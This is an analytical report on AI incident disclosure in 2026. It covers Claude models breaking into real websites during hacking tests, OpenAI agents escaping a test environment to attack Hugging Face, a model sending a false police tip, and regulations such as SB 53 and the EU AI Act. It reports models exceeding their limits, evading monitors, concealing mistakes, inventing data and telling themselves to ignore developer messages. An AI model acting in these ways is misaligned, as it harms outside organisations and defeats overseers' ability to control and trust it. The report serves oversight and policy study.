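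Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from training. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is considerably stronger evidence than the July search, but finding four known incidents is a limited test of the method. A search that caught 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and Anthropic designed this search after it knew what the four incidents looked like. The search also could not detect misconduct that left no trace of internet access, such as damage to Anthropic's own code.

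In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, so these cases do not necessarily contradict the September finding about severity. But some of them came from internal use, which makes it harder to attribute the problem to hacking exercises alone. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

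### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

The August risk report also described a much clearer failure. In February, Anthropic had said the protections on its stronger models included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of any users it exempted from them. But the eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage was still open then, and it included all traffic on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude's answers.

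According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. The fault had also switched off the logging, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations and had to go back to the raw transcripts.

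Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to examine everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

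This check is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. That person's questions would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 had contained a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about 5% of the time, even if readers recognised every such attempt. If ten had, it would have missed them all over 40% of the time.

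A second problem arose in the spring of 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Because of this gap, Anthropic in August raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It had not considered the contractors' platforms at all in its February report, and a protection in the original argument had been missing from a large part of the models' use. Anthropic changed the rating although it had found no victim and no weapon. This went further than the change to the misalignment rating, where Anthropic still thought the older rating was probably defensible. Anthropic added that the discovery made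 it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later investigated and found that the event was larger than OpenAI had first described. About 700 agents, or separate running copies of the models, had taken part in the attack, and about 1,200 had been communicating, according to METR.

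The difference in scale affects how to interpret the incident. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single copy of Claude worked alone, and the company cited the absence of coordination as a reason to think that the misalignment was limited. That reason does not apply to hundreds of agents attacking the same company. A reader who relied on OpenAI's first account would have underestimated how far the behaviour had spread, even if the rest of the account was correct.

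OpenAI had reported somewhat similar behaviour before. Its September 2024 system card for the o1 models described a hacking exercise that had failed to start properly. The model got the answer anyway by going beyond the machine it was supposed to attack. OpenAI called this benign but said it showed elements of power seeking, since the model had gathered extra resources when its original goal proved impossible. The card did not estimate how often this would happen or what many agents might do together, so the Hugging Face attack did not prove it false. The attack did show that the behaviour could become far more serious as models improved. Before July, METR had also warned, in work covering OpenAI and other developers, that agents inside AI companies could plausibly run without human knowledge.

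Mowshowitz used the case to criticise how Anthropic defines its own risks. Anthropic's assessment concentrates on models that do harm on purpose. He argued that the attack on Hugging Face might count as deliberate, but that most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental, including corruption of the company's training process. An assessment that leaves out incidental harm could therefore be correct about the risks it covers and still miss a serious failure.

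The attack is weaker evidence of whether Claude would do the same. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of it, with easily exploited flaws, to test whether models were willing to attack. None of the eight production models tested attacked. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, and that version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This suggests that the danger depends heavily on how a company trains its models, and that one developer's incident is a reason for others to check their own training before revising their ratings.

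### What METR could see and publish

METR did much of the outside checking in these cases, and its access varied a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

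The investigation of the four break-ins has better terms. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. This access lets investigators look for incidents that the company has missed, which they could not do by reviewing a finished report. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

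Giving an outside reviewer more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR saw extensive internal data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objected that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for this subject. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

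Politicians have also asked for more information. In a letter of September 2, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or answered a question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Dividing that number by the amount of internal use would give a rate. Anthropic did publish the full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack in September so that others could examine it.

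### False, unsupported or still standing

Some of the claims were false. Anthropic's classifiers did not cover all the traffic they were supposed to, and the company had not properly vetted everyone who was using Claude without them. Anthropic's own experiments contradicted the July account of why Claude attacked real companies. OpenAI's first description of the attack on Hugging Face understated its extent. Later evidence could settle these claims because they were about particular facts.

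Other claims were unsupported, whether or not they were true. The February rating for automated research, which METR had criticised as unsupported, rested mainly on a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. That weakness could be identified without any incident, and no incident could have fixed it. The September findings similarly weakened the argument that the risk of sabotage was low. Anthropic had treated the clean result of its alignment tests as evidence that its models were safe. If those tests could miss a tendency to attack real companies, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, whatever the true level of risk.

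The break-ins have not overturned the rating of sabotage risk itself. That rating concerned models that might contribute to a global catastrophe, chiefly by pursuing dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic found that Claude never pursued a goal beyond its exercise, never tried to hide the evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. A model with a hidden plan would have had little reason to attract attention by attacking a stranger's website. The break-ins therefore raise the probability of reckless damage much more than the probability of patient sabotage. But METR's complaint from March that Anthropic had never specified what would count against its claim still applies. Anthropic could therefore accommodate four break-ins by raising the rating one step.

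In November, after the September reassessment and the October disclosures, the company still rated misalignment risk as "low". That word is so vague that hardly any incident short of a catastrophe could contradict it.

### From tests to public use

All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in hacking tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company puts on its generally released models. Testers remove these safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic later ran some of its safeguards on the records of the first three incidents. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A separate check on the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have stopped two and mostly failed on the third.

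Customers who use Fable therefore face a lower risk than the incidents suggest. This is not true of the approved partners to whom Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for these partners. Their use of the model differs from the tests mainly in purpose and supervision. The UK AI Security Institute also saw Mythos 5 take a series of unauthorised actions in its own testing, after deliberately giving the model internet access.

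Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, but its own results give some reason for caution. It ran simulated programming tasks that had nothing to do with hacking and that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, and Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%. The newer Opus 5 tried in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic does not know how often customers set Claude an impossible task with an unclear boundary, though among millions of users some surely do.

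The monitoring results are mixed too. Anthropic also tested the system it had described in the August risk report, which searches internal transcripts for sabotage after the fact. That system would have flagged two of the three incidents, but probably not the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5. New monitors that can halt a test while it is running caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they may perform worse on unfamiliar cases.

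Testing can also make incidents more likely than in public use. Companies run hacking exercises many thousands of times, and the exercises reward persistence. A developer that tests heavily and reads its transcripts will find more incidents than one that does neither. Anthropic admits that before July it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had finished, so its clean record until then was partly due to limited review.

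### Faster research without an incident

In November, METR found a different kind of understatement in the August risk report, one that did not involve an incident. Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

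The exact figure matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is tied to a doubling in the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how quickly the models were improving by the autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development at around twice the pace of a year earlier.

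This finding could not have appeared in an incident database, a complaint, or a threat-intelligence report, because when a company's research speeds up, nobody outside loses data or money, and the people who benefit have no reason to object. METR needed the company's private estimates and internal records to see that the public wording was too reassuring. A reader with only the August report could not have told whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a factor of 1.3 or 1.97.

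## What must developers report by law, and would it expose an understated risk?

Anthropic let METR read private figures, which allowed METR to show in November that the company's public wording on research speed was too reassuring. A law can compel companies to hand over information without their consent. By late 2026, California and the European Union both required AI developers to report certain incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. These laws would probably not have exposed most of the understatements found in 2026. The American laws generally require a report only after a death or injury, or after a model has deceived its developer in an especially dangerous way. The public also sees very little of what companies report to the authorities.

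*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a framework hosted by RAND, lists seven choices in designing a reporting system: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident they cover, how far the risk must have materialised, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. How far the risk must have materialised matters most for testing a risk claim. The framework's 2025 paper treats near misses as incidents, but lawmakers have mostly required reports only once a risk has materialised much further.

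### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
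- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply to a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

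Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt. The same law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that leads to property damage.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm, so it is the most useful one for testing a developer's claims. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, for example, depended on the model being very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. But the developer is the first to judge whether a deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that has just rated its risk as low would have to treat the event as evidence against that rating, and it is less likely to do so if it has underestimated the risk.

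A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. A company that fails to notice an incident therefore does not miss either deadline. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It does not have to include transcripts or the amount of use, both of which are needed to test a claimed rate. The public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

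The office and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information, so readers may learn that a model deceived its developer without learning which model or developer.

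A first annual report with no incidents would be very weak evidence that developers rated their risks accurately. Suppose a developer that understated its risk had a 3% chance of a reportable incident within a year, and one that rated it accurately had a 1% chance. A year without a reported incident would favour the accurate rating by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.97, or about 1.02.

The state may learn more from another requirement, that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others, so the confidential summary may be the only account any authority receives of a powerful model that stays inside the company. State officials could compare the summary with the company's public statements,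 although both would come from the company.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and define an incident essentially as California does. Officials would therefore hear about a disaster 12 days sooner, but about few additional events. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by the end of November 2026.

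When New York's governor signed RAISE in December 2025, she announced a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office is to publish annual reports, which could be more useful than California's summaries if they name developers.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose across the EU. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

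The EU's definition of a serious incident covers some harms that SB 53 leaves out. If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU. To count in California, it would have to result from a "loss of control" of the model, a term that is hard to apply to a chatbot that simply gave a bad reply.

The Act does not give a number of days for these reports. The EU's code of practice does, under Commitment 9. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The version published in July 2025 sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

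| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report can therefore be incomplete, which helps because early accounts are often wrong. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers send, so outsiders usually learn that a report exists from the developer or the press.

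### The attack on Hugging Face under these laws

OpenAI has called its agents' attack on Hugging Face its most severe incident of this kind, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The text of SB 53 makes that conclusion unsurprising. The agents escaped their test environment and hacked a company without anyone directing them to, which is the kind of conduct the law associates with catastrophe. But nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception trigger could plausibly have applied. To use it, California would have had to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, that a hacking test was not "designed to elicit" such deception, and that the episode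 demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of OpenAI's less dramatic cases are closer to that trigger. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models also tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. These cases involve deception or resistance to control, but it would be difficult to show that any of them materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

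OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient. It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the attack at all, because the attack did not clearly cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. The code does set a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack.

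In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, seeking more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fischer and Presta had written a week earlier that the AI Office had already opened an investigation, but they may have been describing this preliminary inquiry.

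The companies may have a strong legal defence because the Act exempts research activities and the breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, the case would be about whether the companies assessed their risks properly, which bears more directly on their risk claims than a dispute over late notification.

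### From an incident to a false statement

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, which they can do in a system card. A misleading risk claim in a system card can therefore be illegal.

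Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large developers face one. The Attorney General would need to show that a developer's statement was about catastrophic risk or its management, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was important enough to be material. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but the text does not specify which side has to prove this.

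An Attorney General would find it hard to challenge Anthropic's February rating of sabotage risk as "very low". The company attached no probability to the rating, so the Attorney General would have to establish what "very low" meant before trying to prove that the risk was higher. Anthropic also later argued that its reasoning probably still supported the rating.

A claim about a safeguard is easier to prove false. In February, Anthropic described its classifiers as a protection against biological weapons, although they were not running on contractors' conversations. That statement was about managing catastrophic risk, and it was factually wrong. An honest mistake is legal if the developer took reasonable care, so the dispute would probably be over whether Anthropic believed the statement and whether it was reasonable to make it without checking that the classifiers covered all the company's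 platforms.

The claim that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", could be accurate and still arguably mislead, because the company's private central estimate was just under two. A regulator would have to show that readers would have judged the risk differently if they had known how close the estimate was, and it would need the private version to do so. SB 53 helps a little, because a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

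Employees could also reveal a difference between what a company knows and what it publishes. Under SB 53, a developer cannot stop staff who manage these risks from telling the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law, or punish them for doing so. Unlike an incident report, such a disclosure could expose an understated risk before any incident occurs.

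An incident report may have its greatest legal effect on the developer's later statements. If a company reports in March that a filter failed and claims in April that the filter works, it can hardly argue that it did not know about the problem, because the report establishes that it knew by March. The report also gives the company a reason to correct its risk claims quickly, even if nobody else can read it.

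Signatories to the EU's code promise to update their risk assessment of a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. The Commission could argue that a developer had assessed its risks inadequately or ignored what an incident revealed, without having to prove that a published claim was false. To impose a fine, it would have to find that the developer had been at least negligent, so good faith alone would not be a defence.

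The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack understated its scale, which shows why this power could matter, although a public mistake is not the same as a misleading reply to a regulator.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

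### Washington's demand for disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent's escape, according to Fischer and Presta. But on October 9, 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They had just learned that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The model did not compromise the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications.

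The statement called disclosure "not optional", but it did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what penalties companies would face (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It also did not define an incident or give a deadline beyond "immediately".

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Unless that changes, companies will have a place to send reports, but the government will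 have no clear legal power to punish a company that doesn't send one.

The next day, three federal agencies published explicitly voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

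The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise limits that its operator set explicitly or implicitly, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that risked a control incident, whether or not they risked harm.

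| Event | SB 53 | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Below the threshold, according to California officials | Control incident |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | Almost certainly not reportable | Very likely a control incident |
| A criminal uses a model to hack a company | Reportable only in extreme cases | Not a control incident, because a person directed it |

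In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) draws the same distinction between agents that cross a limit by themselves and agents that someone has manipulated. That distinction fits the scope of Anthropic's misalignment assessments, which exclude intentional misuse. Reports under the federal definition would therefore provide direct evidence about the premises of those assessments, such as how often models break rules without being asked to, but almost no evidence about whether a filter stops criminals.

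The guidance also tells companies to set clear criteria and severity scores before an incident happens. This partly addresses METR's complaint that Anthropic had never specified what misbehaviour would count against its claims. However, a company could still score an incident as severe and leave its risk rating unchanged. The agencies treat common severity scores as future work, so for now companies could score the same event differently. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports, which would give investigators much more than SB 53's short statement.

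Reports of this kind depend on the company noticing the incident. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests. In their guidance, federal agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this monitoring and recommend working with independent auditors, according to Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. If a model can evade the AI that monitors it, its developer may miss incidents and so not report them.

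Voluntary guidance could become binding. California's emergency office may decide that a federal document sets reporting standards at least as strict as those in SB 53. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards, and failing to meet them would break California law. But a developer that prefers SB 53's high threshold would have little reason to choose a stricter standard. The federal standards may also keep changing, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among the subjects that need more work.

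### OpenAI's own deadlines

In September, OpenAI set its own deadlines for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the company's safety and alignment teams, and Fried and Sabin report that employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI gives itself six business days to disclose a case that needs no further work, and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer and have no fixed limit.

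Outsiders can learn more from this policy than from SB 53. OpenAI publishes the cases under its own name, and they can include behaviour that harmed nobody. The six cases it released with the policy could prompt researchers to test other models for the same behaviour. OpenAI said it acted because no industry-wide disclosure standard existed, and it hopes its policy will inform one.

The policy's weakness is that OpenAI decides which cases to disclose and how much investigation each one needs. The most serious cases are likely to involve other organisations, and those cases have no deadline. OpenAI can also change the policy or fail to follow it, and the damage would mostly be to its reputation.

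Developers also share some information privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement's use in practice was unclear in 2025. Such an exchange might prompt a company to look for a problem that a competitor has found, just as OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But the public can't use information shared privately to check either company's claims.

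### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the public learned about the incidents of 2026 through voluntary disclosures, independent research, companies that had been attacked, and government evaluators, even though reporting laws already existed. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | How it could help to test a risk claim |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Provides evidence before anyone suffers harm |
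| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | Covers the settings in which the 2026 break-ins happened |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Checks the developer's first explanation, which has sometimes been wrong |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Helps a victim or investigator find out whose agent was responsible |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Lets investigators reconstruct events and look for earlier cases |
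| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | Could lead companies to report more than the minimum |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them, and share the lessons | Shows whether a promised safeguard exists, and prompts other developers to check theirs |

Requiring developers to report near misses would probably have the largest effect. SB 53 does not exempt incidents during internal use, and the Hugging Face attack went unreported in California mainly because it did too little harm to meet the reporting threshold. Adding internal testing to the law while keeping that threshold would have made no difference. Explicitly covering tests might matter more in the EU, where the companies could otherwise rely on the research exemption.

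A wider reporting duty could produce more reports than an agency can use, so the Stanford researchers wanted to keep the legal duty narrow and leave other reports voluntary. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring full reports of near misses above a certain severity and brief monthly counts of the rest.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations would require developers to disclose how much their models are used, inside or outside the company. If the law required developers to report the number of sessions alongside the number of incidents, the reports would be much more useful for testing claims about how often incidents happen.

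### Should candid reporters get legal protection?

The case for protecting developers who report incidents is that an honest report can be used against them. Hoefer notes that it may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure, and suggests shielding them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system.

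Reports that developers file under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, but the Attorney General may also handle them and can sue a developer over a misleading statement. The developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the report as short as the law allows.

The argument against legal protection is that it could let companies off too lightly. Someone harmed by an AI system might lose the best evidence for a claim, and a company might take fewer precautions if it knew that reporting promptly would spare it the consequences. The White House task force has not published a position on legal protection, but its October statement is closer to this view. In it, the task force demanded that companies compensate for damage and cooperate with law enforcement, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

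The effect of protecting developers from liability depends on how much liability they face now. Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main federal computer-crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. If they are right, protection from that law would take little away from victims, but it would also give companies little reason to be more open. Developers may worry more about lawsuits over users' deaths or over misleading investors. Protection from those lawsuits would be much more valuable to developers and much more harmful to the people suing.

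A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts with other evidence. This works fairly well after a plane crash, which leaves wreckage and witnesses. After an AI incident, the developer often holds the only complete transcript. The rule would therefore have to protect the company's analysis but not the underlying logs, and the company would have to preserve those logs. GovAI recommends only a pilot of legal protection, which would let regulators check whether reporting increased before making the protection permanent.

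*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests an incentive other than immunity for taking part in voluntary systems. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually as long as they participated in good faith. Victims would keep all their rights. But someone would still need access to a developer's own records to judge whether it had reported everything it should have.

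## How much goes unreported, and can the gap be estimated?

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and the public hears about only some of those. A count of public reports on August 31, 2026, would have missed three incidents that made the news soon afterward. Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal in June, and a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Google and OpenAI knew about their own cases, but Anthropic had not yet found the tip.

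Public counts of AI incidents are therefore too low, but it is hard to say by how much. Doctors, ecologists and aviation authorities have dealt with similar undercounts for decades, and some of their methods could work for AI.

### Where an event gets lost

Before the public can count an event, somebody has to notice it and recognise that an AI system was responsible. The developer then has to report it, and somebody has to publish the report.

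The people affected often notice nothing. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Hoefer explains that in the visa case, which Anthropic disclosed in October, a practice copy of the application form had failed to load, so the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. These were also easy to overlook, since the officials who received them may have taken them for forms that somebody had abandoned.

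An organisation can also have the evidence without recognising that AI was involved. The false tip was in the Philadelphia site's records for 81 days before Anthropic told the police where it came from. Claude had posed as a person who might know something about the murder, so an officer reading the tip would have had little reason to suspect a model. Similarly, a company that sees somebody guessing its passwords will probably suspect a criminal before it considers an AI developer's test.

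The developer then has to decide whether the event is worth reporting. Google did not disclose the Gemini break-ins because it did not consider them misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. Google called the episode "mistaken identity" because the model mistook the sites for part of its exercise and stopped when it discovered the error. In July, Anthropic had disclosed a similar case, in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a fictional target's name. Opus 4.7 did not stop, so Google had some reason to treat its own case as less serious. But if each company sets its own standard for disclosure, one may disclose the same behaviour that another leaves unreported.

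Even a published report can omit details needed to match it with other records. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the police issued their own statement.

These losses multiply. With invented figures, 1,000 incidents could shrink like this:

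| What has to happen | Share that gets through | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the event | 40% | 400 |
| Somebody recognises that AI was responsible | 50% | 200 |
| The developer reports it | 25% | 50 |
| Somebody publishes the report | 50% | 25 |

In this example, the public would see 25 of the 1,000 incidents, or 2.5%. If a law made developers report every recognised incident, the public count would rise to 100, but the other 900 would still be missing because nobody had recognised them.

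### Three delays

The three incidents from the summer of 2026 have dates for at least some of these steps:

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Disclosed | Time before the developer knew | Time from then to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | September 28 | October 7, to the police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, to the agency | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
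| Gemini break-ins | May | Late July | September 18, to the public | Two to three months | Seven to eight weeks |

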